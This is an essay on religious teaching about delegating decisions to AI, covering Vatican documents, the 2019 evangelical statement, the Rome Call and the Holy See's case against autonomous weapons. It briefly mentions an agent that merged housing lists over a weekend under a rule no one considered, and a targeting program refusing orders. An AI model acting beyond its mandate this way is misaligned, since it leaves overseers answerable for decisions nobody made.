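In the same passage, Leo also objects that exclusion by algorithm looks neutral and objective, which makes it hard to challenge, and that compassion, mercy and forgiveness disappear as "real political actions". Having a manager sign the refusal letter solves neither problem unless the manager is able and willing to reopen the claim.

Leo then says that a system which excludes people without any possibility of appeal is itself at fault, and is not just a neutral tool used badly, because its criteria already contradict human dignity. This is one of his firmest statements about civilian uses of AI. It also suggests that an automated refusal might be tolerable if the claimant could appeal. Leo doesn't say in this passage who should hear the appeal, but his remarks about mercy imply that it should be a person, since a second program would be no more capable of mercy than the first.

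It is hard to see why the absolute ban should cover a change of blood-pressure tablets but not the loss of a disability benefit, which could do far more harm. Part of the answer may be that a doctor has a personal duty to each patient, while a bank owes an applicant much less. A large lender may also receive more applications than its staff could read, and software may treat applicants more fairly than a prejudiced loan officer would. *Antiqua et Nova* says that AI could help organizations identify people in need and counter discrimination. These points could justify different rules for surgery and credit cards, but they do little to justify a milder rule for disability benefits, where the official does have a duty to the claimant and a mistake can leave her unable to pay the rent.

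### What each reason would require

An office could satisfy one of the reasons in these documents while ignoring the others. Conscience is the hardest to satisfy. *Antiqua et Nova* says that only a human being is a moral agent, who can follow conscience and judge with prudence. Leo adds in *Magnifica Humanitas* that AI systems do not know "from within" what love, work or responsibility mean. They adapt statistically to data, whereas people grow through their choices, mistakes and forgiveness. If this is why people must decide, an official has to think about the claim itself, because her conscience plays no part in judging a refusal she signs unread.

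A critic could reply that many officials have never been poor or seriously ill, so their experience doesn't guarantee that they understand the claimant. Leo could answer that they can at least learn from meeting her. The departments weaken their case by writing that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment", which suggests that a better system might. Their wider argument needs the stronger claim, which they make elsewhere, that only persons are moral agents.

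Mercy requires an official with the power to make exceptions. If the rules oblige a clerk to refuse everyone who misses a deadline, replacing the software with the clerk makes the office no more merciful. The bank managers whom Lee and colleagues interviewed mostly lacked the power to make exceptions. But a clerk who has it may use it to favor people she likes. Some Church documents express concern about prejudice in data, and this favoritism warrants concern too.

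The International Theological Commission's doubts about automated decisions concern conditions that could change. The theologians question how reliable the data are, what criteria programmers use to process them, and which biases or powerful interests influence the work. If an audit showed that a lender's software was accurate and less biased than its loan officers, these doubts would shrink, but an argument from conscience or mercy would be unaffected.

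The note's best-known phrase, that AI should "assist, not replace, human judgment", comes from a passage on employment. The departments argue there that work gives people meaning and helps them develop, so technology should promote it. This argument protects the clerk more than the claimant, because it would be a reason to keep the clerk's judgment even if claimants did no better as a result. Near the end of the note, the departments support the phrase more broadly, saying that AI should complement human intelligence rather than replace its richness.

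### Responsibility without judgment

Responsibility is the easiest of these reasons to satisfy on paper. *Antiqua et Nova* says that the complexity of AI systems makes it difficult to determine who is at fault. It therefore calls for "ultimate responsibility for decisions made using AI" to rest with human decision-makers. It also holds people who use AI and follow its results responsible for "the power they have delegated", which accepts that people do delegate power to AI.

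Large organizations already work in a similar way. A government minister answers to parliament for thousands of decisions by officials without considering each one. Traditionally, though, an official did consider each one. If the official now leaves a case to software, the minister is still responsible, but perhaps nobody has judged the case.

Someone can also judge a claim well without being answerable for the decision. An anonymous reviewer might study the claim carefully and reach a fair result, while the claimant never learns the reviewer's name and has nobody to question. Leo's definition of accountability in *Magnifica Humanitas* would exclude this, because it requires that people be able to identify who must account for a decision, justify it, monitor it and, when necessary, challenge it and repair the harm. An official who has to justify a refusal also needs reasons for it. But she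 can wait for a complaint before looking for them, and many people whose claims fail never complain.

The rule on medical treatment avoids this problem because it requires both the decision and the weight of responsibility to stay with a person. A hospital that let software choose treatments and named a doctor to answer for them would meet only the second requirement.

The texts also disagree about how widely to spread responsibility. The note and the encyclical divide it among those who design, manage and use a system. The Pontifical Academy for Life wants to distinguish errors caused by a doctor's improper use of the software from those that are the fault of the hospital or the AI company. The Vatican City decree, by contrast, makes the official who uses AI in an administrative procedure solely responsible for the outcome. This probably means legal responsibility for the official act, and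 the same sentence requires AI to respect the official's power to decide. Still, it seems unfair for one official to answer alone for the faults of software that others chose and configured.

Bishops in the United States have used even less specific wording. *10 Essential Steps for Keeping Artificial Intelligence at the Service of Humanity*, a one-page list from the United States Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB), includes the step "Ensure Human Beings Are Responsible for Decision-Making". This could mean that people must make decisions themselves or that they must take the blame for them, and the list doesn't specify which. According to the USCCB's *Positions on Artificial Intelligence*, one of the conference's committees supports legislation that promotes "the moral agency of humans in decision-making". This comes closer to requiring human judgment, since a moral agent has to act and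 not just accept blame. Neither document names a particular decision that people must make themselves.

### How much attention is enough?

A hospital may accept that a doctor must judge every treatment, yet still give her forty software recommendations to approve in one morning. The note demands that she use all her skill and intelligence, but it doesn't explain how to handle the forty cases. The Pontifical Academy for Life gives more guidance, warning doctors against being "hypnotized" by impressive technology and saying that they must always question AI recommendations "from outside". This seems to mean checking a recommendation against something other than the software, such as an examination of the patient.

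The word "always" creates a practical difficulty. If the doctor checks all forty recommendations thoroughly, the software may save her little time. If she checks only the surprising ones, she will miss errors that look ordinary. The academy doesn't say whether a quick check would be enough for routine cases.

The academy also says that doctors should be able to understand and explain how the software generates its recommendations. But *Antiqua et Nova* acknowledges that deep neural networks, the kind of program behind most current AI, make this difficult. Applied strictly, the academy's standard would keep much of current AI out of hospitals. A doctor could more easily explain why the patient's symptoms and test results support the recommendation. This would be useful to the patient, but it is a lower standard than explaining how the software reached its answer.

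The Vatican City decree addresses this through checks on the system. Its offices must verify that AI results are correct, reliable and appropriate. They need a report on the likely impact of AI before introducing it into an administrative procedure, and another on its effects six months after the change. The second report could show that officials had approved all of the software's recommendations, which would suggest rubber-stamping, but the decree doesn't require anyone to count approvals.

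There is a case for leaving the amount of attention unspecified. A repeat prescription needs less thought than an amputation, so a fixed number of minutes for each decision would make little sense. Catholic teaching documents also tend to state principles and leave their application to the prudence of people who know the circumstances. But a text can be more specific without prescribing minutes, as the Vatican's court rule is when it lists the tasks that a judge must do in person. A similar rule for the benefits office could require an official to read the claimant's own statement and decide which facts matter before seeing the software's recommendation.

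## Where do evangelical, other religious and interfaith statements draw the line?

Catholic documents name at least some decisions that a person must make, but most of the Protestant and interfaith texts discussed here don't. Those texts say that people remain responsible for what machines do, but leave open whether a person must judge each case. They might not rule out software refusing the disabled woman's benefit claim if an official takes the blame for any mistake.

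### The Evangelical Statement of 2019

The Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC), the public-policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, released *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles* in Washington on 11 April 2019. According to Christianity Today's *The Gospel of AI* (2019), about 65 evangelical leaders initially endorsed it, including pastors, professors and the convention's president, J. D. Greear. Jason Thacker, the ERLC's creative director, led the project. The statement has twelve articles, each stating what the signers affirm and deny.

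In Article 3, on moral responsibility, the signers welcome AI that informs and aids moral decision-making, and they grant that it often matches or exceeds human ability at processing data and "making determinations". But they deny that people "can or should cede our moral accountability or responsibilities" to any AI that will ever exist, because they believe God will judge only human beings, both for their own actions and for those of the tools they create.

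This reason doesn't depend on what AI can do. Pope Francis based his case partly on the limits of computing, so better computers could weaken it, but no improvement in software would make a machine answerable to God. This reason also gives officials a motive that ordinary accountability doesn't, since a clerk who expects to answer to God should care about the refusals that nobody challenges.

The article does less for the claimant, because God's judgment of the clerk does not explain the refusal to her or help her pay her rent. The signers don't say how to divide the guilt among the programmer who set the threshold, the manager who bought the software and the clerk who signed the letter. David Brenner, a lawyer and founding member of the group AI and Faith, told Christianity Today that the statement was strong in theology but weaker on practical issues.

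### Ceding the decision or ceding the blame

It is unclear whether Article 3 forbids people to let machines make moral decisions or only to let machines take the blame. The scientist Joshua Swamidass raised the problem in the Wall Street Journal soon after the statement's release. A self-driving car may have to choose between endangering its passengers and hitting a pedestrian. Swamidass found the statement unclear but thought it seemed to oppose delegating such choices to AI, and he feared it could lead to needless bans on technology that saves lives.

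The software engineer Jonathan Bartlett replied in Mind Matters' *A Critic of the Evangelical Statement on AI Misunderstands the Issues* (2019) that the article concerns only blame. If a self-driving car kills someone, he wrote, the car is not guilty and its makers cannot use it as an excuse. In his view, the makers are "merely making the decisions ahead of time" and remain responsible if those decisions are wrong.

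Bartlett's account works well for a rule that somebody wrote, such as a programmer's instruction that the car brake before swerving. But a car that learned to drive from millions of recorded journeys may react in a way that nobody considered. Bartlett anticipates this case and says that programmers who leave decisions to large quantities of data are still responsible. That keeps the blame on people, but it gives up the claim that somebody made the decision in advance. The city official who let an agent merge two housing lists over a weekend would likewise be answerable for a rule about empty income boxes that no one had thought about.

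The wording gives Swamidass some support. The signers mention "responsibilities" as well as accountability, and a judge's responsibilities include hearing the case. The article's last sentence says that humans alone bear "the responsibility for moral decision making", which could mean either the duty to decide or the blame for a bad decision. Russell Moore, then president of the ERLC, may have had the duty in mind. *ERLC's AI statement voices hope, concern* (Strode, 2019) reports that he warned at the launch of "the temptation to outsource moral decisions to algorithms".

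Bartlett's reading is still the better one. The signers deny not only that people should cede their accountability but that they *can*. This makes sense if they mean guilt, because on their view a machine cannot take on anyone's guilt. The denial would be false if they meant decisions, since an office plainly can let software settle a claim. The signers also explain their denial only by saying whom God will judge, and the article never requires a person to make or review any particular decision.

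### Medicine, policing and war

The statement's article on medicine supports using AI for diagnosis and treatment, and says developers and doctors should follow ordinary principles of medical ethics, such as patient autonomy and justice. It warns against letting utilitarian reasoning about the distribution of care override human dignity, much as the Vatican departments reject rationing by efficiency. But unlike them, it does not forbid delegating treatment decisions to AI. The article would allow an insulin pump that adjusts its own doses. It might also allow software to choose a patient's chemotherapy, if the patient consented and somebody was accountable for the result.

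The article on bias calls for continual human oversight of AI, but also recommends using AI to find and remove bias in human decisions. The signers therefore see human judgment as both a possible source of injustice and a safeguard against it.

They accept police use of AI for investigation and surveillance but condemn uses that dehumanize people or suppress free expression. Suppose police software matches a face on a shop's camera to a driving licence photograph. Officers may use the match, but the article doesn't say whether they must compare the pictures themselves, or look for other evidence, before they arrest anyone.

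The article on war goes further, requiring "human oversight or review" of lethal action "conducted or substantially enabled by AI". The signers also deny that anyone can delegate human agency or culpability in war to a machine. However, the word "conducted" allows AI to carry out an attack. An officer who watches a screen and can call off a strike provides oversight, although Human Rights Watch would describe that officer as on the loop rather than in it. "Review" is looser, because a commander could review an attack after it had killed someone.

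The Gospel Coalition's *Why Christians Should Lead the Ban on Killer Robots* nevertheless cites these lines to support a complete ban. It argues from just war theory, the Christian tradition on when and how a war may be fought, which forbids deliberate attacks on people who pose no threat. According to the article, God gave human beings a moral sense that lets them tell a threat from an innocent person, and no pattern-matching algorithm can do the same.

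The 2019 signers did not go that far. They thought AI might protect civilians better, which would be hard to believe if algorithms could never tell civilians from soldiers. The Gospel Coalition's argument can also be tested, since engineers can measure how often a system and a soldier each mistake a farmer for a fighter. If the system made fewer mistakes, defenders of a ban would need a reason other than accuracy.

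### Southern Baptist texts since 2023

In June 2023, delegates to the Southern Baptist Convention's annual meeting in New Orleans adopted the resolution *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies*. It cites the 2019 statement and says that people alone bear moral responsibility for developing and using these tools. It also calls on leaders in government and industry to regulate and use AI with the utmost care. The resolution never mentions decisions, so it doesn't reserve any for people.

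The resolution's account of human dignity helps to explain this. The delegates expected AI to surpass human ability in some respects, but they held that human worth comes from bearing God's image, not from what people do or contribute, so no advance in AI can reduce anyone's dignity. By that reasoning, an official also loses no dignity when software takes over her judging. An objection to delegating judgment would need another argument, perhaps that claimants' dignity entitles them to be heard by a person, and the delegates didn't make one.

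None of the eleven texts in the Southern Baptist Convention's *Proposed Resolutions* (2026), prepared for the June 2026 meeting in Orlando, is about AI. The closest is a proposal on physically gathered churches, which accepts digital tools as aids but says they cannot replace the personal ministry of pastors and members. Religion News Service's *Southern Baptists oppose amnesty, political violence, women pastors at annual meeting* (2026) reported that delegates adopted eleven nonbinding resolutions at the meeting.

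That proposal is about online church, not AI, but it contains an argument about decisions. Its drafters say that Christ promises his "active, validating presence" over a church's collective decisions when its members gather to resolve matters in prayer. They cite a passage in Matthew's Gospel that follows instructions for dealing with a member who has done wrong. On this view, the authority of a judgment depends on who gathers to make it, so a congregation that expelled a man because software recommended it, without meeting, would not have made a church decision, however sound the recommendation.

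Southern Baptist leaders have written most fully about AI inside their own churches. According to Christianity Daily's *ERLC Issues Caution Against Reliance on AI in Sermon Preparation*, an ERLC guide for ministers says that AI may help a pastor prepare but must never substitute for his calling to preach. In April 2026, pastors, professors and representatives of every Southern Baptist agency met in Tennessee to draft a longer text. The *Brentwood Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Christian Ministry* (2026), published that June by Lifeway, the convention's publishing house, tells ministers not to outsource "the personal nature of Christian ministry" to machines. It says AI should never replace counselling, mentoring or personal discipleship (guiding someone in the Christian life).

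The drafters object because they believe that God calls people to love and care for one another, and that the Holy Spirit changes the person who teaches as well as the person who learns. A pastor who leaves a grieving widow to talk with a chatbot deprives her of his company and misses a chance to grow. The objection has little to do with errors or blame, so the chatbot would be wrong for the job even if its advice were perfect, though ministers must still check everything they get from AI because it makes mistakes.

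The Brentwood Statement also limits some kinds of advice, warning that AI can tell ministers things about their congregations that are "not always wise for us to know". For example, a program might go through attendance and donation records and flag a couple whose marriage may be failing. The pastor would delegate nothing, since he would still make every decision about what to do next, but the statement might still discourage him from looking. The Baptist warning protects the couple's privacy and their trust in the pastor. The Vatican's rule for its judges also restricts both advice and delegation, but it does so to protect the assessment of evidence.

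### What the Rome Call says about decisions

The Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020) comes from a Vatican body, but its sponsors meant it for companies, governments and international organizations as well. It sets out six principles:

1. Transparency: in principle, people must be able to get an explanation of how an AI system works.
2. Inclusion: developers must consider the needs of all human beings.
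3. Responsibility: those who design and deploy AI must act responsibly and openly.
4. Impartiality: nobody should build bias into AI or act on it.
5. Reliability: the systems must work reliably.
6. Security and privacy: the systems must be secure and respect users' privacy.

None of the six requires a person to make or approve a decision. The introduction expresses hope for a future in which technology supports people "rather than gradually" replacing them, but this concerns the direction of society and sets no rule for a benefits office. Elsewhere the text assumes that algorithms make decisions. It refers to the "decision-making criteria" of algorithmic agents and states that people should be able to learn the logic behind them.

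Suppose the benefits office lets software refuse claims on its own. The office tells the woman that software refused her claim because her reported working hours exceeded the limit. Tests show that the software is reliable, secure and unbiased, and the office accepts responsibility for it. This arrangement could satisfy all six principles, even though nobody read the hospital letter showing that she had stopped work. Francis's warning to the Call's supporters about asylum seekers would count against the arrangement, but the Call itself does not prohibit it.

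The Call's sponsors say it will be essential to consider some form of a "duty of explanation", though they do not impose one. The duty would cover a system's purpose and objectives as well as its criteria, and in this respect it asks for more than a human signature would provide. If the office bought the software to cut spending by a tenth, the claimant could learn that and use it in an appeal. A clerk who signed the refusal might not know about the target.

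The campaign's website words some principles more strictly than the signed text. The signed text says that AI must be explainable "in principle", while Rome Call's *The Call* says that everyone must be able to understand it. The website also renames responsibility as accountability, and says that "there must always be someone who takes responsibility for what a machine does". The signed text addresses designers and deployers in general, so each could say that the other was responsible. The website's rule prevents this, but someone could still take responsibility for the software without having looked at the woman's claim.

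### Who signed it, and what the signatures commit them to

The first signatories in February 2020 were the Pontifical Academy for Life, Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and Italy's ministry of innovation. Fortune (2020) noted that Facebook, Google and Amazon were absent. Cisco had signed by July 2024, when AFP's *Eastern religions join call for ethical AI* (2024) reported on a signing in Japan.

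Jewish and Muslim leaders joined the Rome Call at the Vatican on 10 January 2023. FAO's *AI Ethics* (2023) shows Sheikh Al Mahfoudh Bin Bayyah of the Abu Dhabi Peace Forum and Rabbi Eliezer Simha Weisz, a member of the Council of the Chief Rabbinate of Israel, beside Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, then head of the academy. Paglia presented the event as a step towards peace, mutual respect and dialogue (Rome Call, 2023).

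On 10 July 2024, leaders of Buddhist, Sikh, Shinto and other groups signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics in Hiroshima. Religions for Peace Japan's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024) reports eleven world religions, sixteen new signatories and more than 150 participants. Benanti presented an addendum there on governing generative AI. The organizers also issued the *Hiroshima Appeal* (2024), which recalls the atomic bomb and asks for ethically responsible development of AI. Francis said in a message to the gathering that no machine should ever choose to take a human life, Independent Catholic News reported. The Rome Call doesn't mention weapons.

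The organizers concluded from these signatures that the Call's platform represents most people on the planet, since 85 per cent of the world's people identify with a religious tradition and leaders of all the major religions have signed. InDepthNews' *Religious Leaders, Academic Experts and Tech Leaders Discuss AI Ethics for Peace* repeats the claim. The conclusion doesn't follow, because a Buddhist in Thailand has not agreed to anything when the head of a Japanese Buddhist organization signs. The signatures do show that leaders with very different beliefs found nothing in the text they had to refuse.

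That agreement is less surprising because the text quotes the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and never mentions God, scripture or prudence. A Shinto priest and a Microsoft executive can both accept it without adopting a Catholic account of conscience. The declaration states that all people have reason and conscience. The sponsors could have argued from this that a being with a conscience should judge the benefits claim, but they used it to argue for freedom, dignity and protection from discrimination.

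The Call's sponsors created no inspector, complaints procedure or penalty to enforce it, and in the closing lines they only "express their desire to work together". On the website, this becomes a commitment to "follow and comply with" the principles, again with no stated consequence for companies that fail to. Fortune predicted in 2020 that critics would find the Call vague, impractical and short of enforcement mechanisms, and critics of such pledges also suspect companies of signing for their reputation. According to the text, some of its aims need legal regulation, so the sponsors seem to have expected governments to handle enforcement.

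Christian and Jewish leaders signed a later interfaith text, the *Joint Statement on Ethics and Artificial Intelligence*, at a summit in Rome on 23 October 2025. Its language is closer to a rule about control, since it urges developers and users to keep AI under human control. Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders* lists Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals, and the Israeli thinker Micah Goodman among the signatories. One report from Kim's association says participants in Rome signed the Rome Call, but the association's later account of a 2026 summit in Athens refers to a Joint Statement.

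Participants in Athens reaffirmed that statement as the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* appeared in Rome. The National Association of Evangelicals' *Athens Summit Moves AI Ethics From Principles to Action* lists its five principles as accuracy, transparency, privacy, security, and human dignity and the common good. Human control is not a separate principle, and it could mean little more than the ability to switch a system off. The benefits office has that ability even while its software refuses claims. Only the principle of dignity could require a person to judge those claims, and Southern Baptists have affirmed dignity without drawing that conclusion.

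### Moral agency and human sin

The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints has a reason to protect the act of choosing itself, because it teaches that God gave people moral agency, the power to choose and act for themselves, and that using it well is a main purpose of life on earth. David Bednar, one of its apostles (the church's senior leaders after its president), warned young adults in 2024 that they might surrender this agency to AI and become objects that others act upon. He later urged members to seek the Holy Ghost and personal revelation when deciding how to use the technology. He and fellow apostle Gerrit Gong say that AI should support and "not supplant".

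For example, the lay leader of a congregation may have to decide whether to pay a family's rent from church funds, and he will pray about it. Software could list the family's income and debts, but according to Latter-day Saint teaching it could not receive an answer to his prayer. If he simply approved whatever it recommended, he would be giving up the agency that Bednar wants members to keep, even though the decision was formally his.

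The 2019 evangelical signers don't have this argument against rubber-stamping. But it protects the person who decides more than the person who needs the money. If a government replaced its clerks with software that refused benefits on its own, no clerk would be left to surrender anything, and the argument would apply only to the officials who set up the system.

In a briefing, the Sydney Anglican Social Issues Committee puts more emphasis on human sin, which it sees as the root of moral danger. It says technology can amplify pride and greed but doesn't cause them, so it calls for repentance, accountability and wise stewardship. The committee also doubts claims that machines have moral capacity, and asks whether such claims merely redefine moral reasoning as a function that a machine can perform.

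The doctrine of sin supports human responsibility, but it gives no special reason to trust a human judge. An official can refuse a claim out of contempt for the claimant or a wish to go home early. A program has neither motive, though its makers may have built their own faults into it. Tripp Parker, an Amazon manager who signed the 2019 statement, found it somewhat "anemic" on how sin affects AI development. A fuller account would probably call for checks on the developer, the software and the official, since human faults can affect decisions whichever of them is in charge.

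### Where these texts allow more than Rome does

A Catholic hospital that follows *Antiqua et Nova* may not let software choose a patient's chemotherapy, while a Baptist hospital could do so without breaking any rule in the 2019 statement or the 2023 resolution. They also differ on lethal force. Pope Leo XIV says nobody may entrust it to machines, but the evangelical signers allow AI to use it under oversight or review. The positions are closer on decisions about jobs, credit and benefits, where the Catholic texts mostly warn rather than forbid.

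The Rome Call may be so permissive because a coalition had to agree on it. The Vatican academy that wrote it has since backed the ban on delegating treatment decisions. But the evangelical signers were writing for people who shared their faith, and they could have been as strict as they liked. They are lenient because they care most that each person answers to God, and people can answer for a machine's decisions as well as for their own. *Antiqua et Nova* relies on the exercise of prudence, so in its view something is already lost when no person judges a case.

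The evangelical position has practical advantages. It allows a self-driving car that brakes faster than any driver could, and it doesn't require a doctor to pretend that she weighed forty recommendations in a morning. A manager who is responsible for a whole system might also test it more carefully than a clerk would check a single claim. But testing can only show how often the system is wrong, and doesn't give someone whose claim was wrongly decided a chance to explain why.

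The Brentwood Statement's emphasis on relationships could fill part of that gap if churches applied it beyond the pastor's own work. Suppose a Baptist church runs a food bank and uses software to decide how many parcels each family gets. Under the 2019 statement, the church could let the software decide as long as someone was accountable for the decisions. The Brentwood Statement, which says that people are "not simply problems to be solved", would also call for a volunteer to sit down with the family. The volunteer might learn that a grandmother had moved in that week, but the family would still get the same number of parcels unless the church let the volunteer change it.

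## Why does the Holy See hold that no machine may decide to kill?

The evangelical leaders who signed the 2019 statement would let AI carry out an attack if people oversaw or reviewed it, but the Holy See would not. For more than a decade, its diplomats have argued that a person must make every decision to kill. They have made this argument mostly in Geneva, in talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty from the early 1980s that restricts land mines and other weapons that are especially dangerous to civilians. The Holy See is only an observer at the United Nations, but it is a full party to this convention.

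The talks concern lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The Catholic Spirit's *Vatican official* reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines them as weapons that can select and attack targets without human intervention, and that the land mine was the first. A mine explodes under whoever steps on it, while a newer weapon might circle over a valley for six hours and attack anyone who matches a stored description of an enemy fighter. The user of either weapon probably doesn't know who or what it will hit, as the ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* points out.

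### Thirteen years of statements

Archbishop Silvano Tomasi, then the Holy See's representative in Geneva, discussed both autonomous weapons and drones at the convention's annual meeting (Tomasi, 2013, *Holy See Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Drones*). A crew on the ground decides when an ordinary armed drone fires, so his discussion of both weapons suggests that he was troubled by killing at a distance as well as killing by machine.

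In May 2014, governments held an expert meeting on autonomous weapons. Archbishop Tomasi noted in his speech that its mandate was only to discuss them (Vatican Radio, *Archbishop Tomasi*, 2014). He told the experts that "meaningful human involvement is absolutely essential" in decisions over life and death (Vatican Radio, *Vatican official voices opposition to automated weapons systems*, 2014). He also said that no amount of programming could make such weapons comply with international human rights law. In April 2015 he made a narrower request. Vatican Radio (2015) reported that he thought it wise to prohibit lethal robots that humans cannot effectively control. Such a ban might still allow a robot that picks its own targets while an operator can stop it.

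Vatican News' *Holy See urges international agreement on killer robots* (2021) reports that, by the convention's Sixth Review Conference in December 2021, most governments wanted legal limits, but the United States, the United Kingdom and Russia were resisting them. The Holy See wanted a moratorium and an international organization for AI. In October 2025, the Holy See (2025) compared weapons without meaningful human control to land mines, which any passer-by can set off. It backed the UN Secretary-General's call for a treaty by 2026.

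In January 2026, by contrast, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth circulated a memo on speeding up military AI. A month later, the Holy See warned the Conference on Disarmament, a permanent UN forum, that humanity had reached "a critical juncture", according to Crux's *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons development* (2026).

### The working paper of November 2026

The Holy See made its fullest proposal in a working paper for the Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. According to Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the paper is dated 19 November and has four parts, including one on "effective and self-aware human agency".

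The Holy See asks governments to stop developing and using lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) now and to negotiate a binding treaty. According to InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026), the treaty would ban some of these weapons and regulate the rest. The ban would cover weapons that target human beings and those "whose use can be expected to cause accidental human casualties".

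A ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles would probably fall outside the ban, at least on the open sea. An anti-tank drone is a harder case because its software looks for a vehicle, so a manufacturer could say that it doesn't target people, even though the crew's deaths are hardly accidental. The sensible reading is that a weapon targets people when its user expects it to kill them, and a treaty would have to state this.

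PCh24.pl's *Stolica Apostolska podkreśla* (2026) summarizes, in Polish, the Holy See's section on human agency, which holds that technical support must stay subordinate to human judgment and that identifiable people must answer for what they decide. The Holy See also warns that relying heavily on automated assessments can weaken a person's independent judgment even where formal oversight exists. It therefore allows an officer to use AI but doesn't treat the officer's approval as proof that a person decided.

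### A machine has no conscience

In paragraph 198 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV argues that moral judgment cannot be reduced to calculation because it involves conscience, personal responsibility and recognition of the other as a person. He concludes that it is wrong to entrust "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to artificial systems. The working paper adds the premise linking these two claims, that machines "can make only calculations" (quoted in Catholic World Report's *Holy See to UN weapons conference*, 2026).

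The conclusion also needs a premise that Leo doesn't state: nobody may kill a person unless someone has made a moral judgment about killing that person. This premise would explain why the Holy See sees land mines and autonomous weapons as similar. Someone who lays a mine makes a judgment about a field, but can't make one about killing the child who crosses it ten years later.

The working paper applies the argument to the laws of war. These require an attacker to distinguish fighters from civilians and to respect proportionality, meaning that the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military advantage. The Holy See holds that both tasks call for human virtues that no machine can replace, InfoVaticana reports.

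This argument is more convincing about proportionality than about distinction. Telling a rifle from a length of irrigation pipe depends largely on seeing clearly, and software may do it better than a frightened 19-year-old soldier. But suppose a drone finds a commander asleep in a house with a family of five. Better cameras cannot settle whether killing him would justify killing the family. A programmer could set a limit in the software, such as two civilian deaths for a commander of that rank, but the machine would then apply a judgment that somebody made without knowing about this house.

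A soldier can also decide, as a matter of conscience, not to kill someone the law allows him to kill. George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War, wrote about an enemy soldier who ran along a trench half-dressed, holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell didn't shoot, because the man was "visibly a fellow-creature". The soldier was a lawful target, and a machine that followed the laws of war perfectly would have fired. This is probably the clearest example of what Leo means by recognizing the other as a person.

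A critic could answer that many soldiers would have fired too, and that an engineer could program a machine to spare half-dressed men. But the engineer would have to foresee such cases, and Orwell had not foreseen his. A more capable model might recognize the situation without any instruction, and the Holy See would then have to base its objection on what a machine is. Archbishop Ettore Balestrero, one of Tomasi's successors, did so in 2024, when he called machines "objects and not subjects" that cannot truly think, feel or decide (Vatican News, *Holy See urges ethical oversight of lethal autonomous weapons*, 2024). Nass (2026), in *Machines must never decide over life and death*, likewise argues that a machine without conscience or an understanding of human dignity should never hold the power to kill.

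In the same paragraph, Leo says it is still important to instil values and sound judgment in AI systems as far as possible, and to let AI models "establish appropriate boundaries". A targeting program might therefore refuse an order to bomb a hospital, even though it may never order a bombing itself. Treating the two differently makes sense because an officer can usually reconsider a refusal but cannot undo a death. This reasoning fails when a defensive system refuses to stop a missile, because that refusal could cause deaths.

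### Responsibility disappears

Balestrero also said that nobody can hold a machine accountable for its actions. If the drone kills a farmer, a court cannot punish it. The programmer has never heard of the farmer, and the commander may say that the software had passed its tests. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that nobody could fairly be blamed for what a sufficiently autonomous weapon does.

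Leo is more worried about people who want to avoid blame. *Santa Sé pede à ONU proibição de armas autônomas com inteligência artificial* (Payne, 2026) reports his December 2025 warning that political and military leaders increasingly evade responsibility by delegating life-and-death decisions to machines. On this view, the leaders are still responsible, but delegating the decisions helps them hide it.

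But this argument for a ban weakens as governments get better at assigning responsibility. A law could make the commander answerable for everyone the drone kills, and a commander facing prison might well keep it on the ground. As in the benefits office, though, someone can be held responsible without anyone having judged the case, so the argument for a ban still has to rest on conscience.

### Victims become data

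Leo writes that AI makes conflict faster and more impersonal, "thus reducing victims to data". The drone over the valley has only sensor data about a man, perhaps his height, his walk and the object on his shoulder. If these match the profile closely enough, it attacks. The working paper objects that this separates decision-makers from the "human cost of conflicts".

*The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), a post on the ICRC's blog, makes the same point about the person who sends the weapon. It complains that whoever authorized the attack "is never made to look the killing in the eye", and that one life or thousands can end without anybody feeling the weight of the decision.

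Artillery is an obvious objection to this argument, because for more than a century crews have killed people they couldn't see. A gunner who fires at a map reference sees even less of the victims than the drone's camera records. The Holy See could accept the comparison and say that distance was already a problem, as Tomasi's statement on drones suggests. Or it could say that the gunner at least knows that this shell, fired now, may kill people, while the officer who launched the drone five hours ago might not know when it attacks.

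It is harder to say whom this wrongs. The dead man loses his life whether a person or a machine decided to kill him. He could complain that nobody considered him first, as the prisoner in Pope Francis's example could complain of having no hearing, but enemies in battle seldom give each other a hearing. Leo seems at least as concerned about the survivors, since he fears that such weapons will lead people to see violence as inevitable and to think only about how to optimize it. The working paper adds that rebuilding after a war depends partly on how the two sides fought it. A village may find it harder to make peace with an army that let machines decide which villagers to kill.

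### War becomes easier to start

In paragraph 197, Leo repeats the Holy See's recent observation that easily deployed autonomous weapons make war more "feasible". A government that sends machines loses fewer of its own soldiers, so it faces less protest. Leo thinks making war more feasible violates the principle that armed force is a last resort in legitimate self-defence.

War could also start by accident. According to the working paper, "unforeseen interactions between algorithms of opposing factions" could cause rapid escalation that nobody can control. Something similar happened in finance on 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped to drive American share prices down sharply within minutes, though they recovered most of the loss soon afterwards. Exchanges can halt trading and cancel bad trades, but two armies whose drones have begun firing at each other have no equivalent authority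 to step in, and the deaths cannot be reversed.

Neither claim depends on what machines lack, such as a conscience, so both may persuade governments that don't share the Catholic account of the person. Both can also be tested against evidence, though there is little of it. Armour and high-altitude bombers also protect soldiers, and cheap drones can help a small country resist a large invader, which might deter some wars.

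The point about risk also has little bearing on who should decide. A remotely piloted drone keeps soldiers as safe as an autonomous one does, so a war fought entirely by remote human operators could be just as tempting to start. The danger of escalation is more specific to delegation, because a person who must approve each attack slows the exchange down.

### What the encyclical requires in war

Leo says in paragraph 199 that it is not enough to invoke ethics in general, and he gives three criteria for judging military AI.

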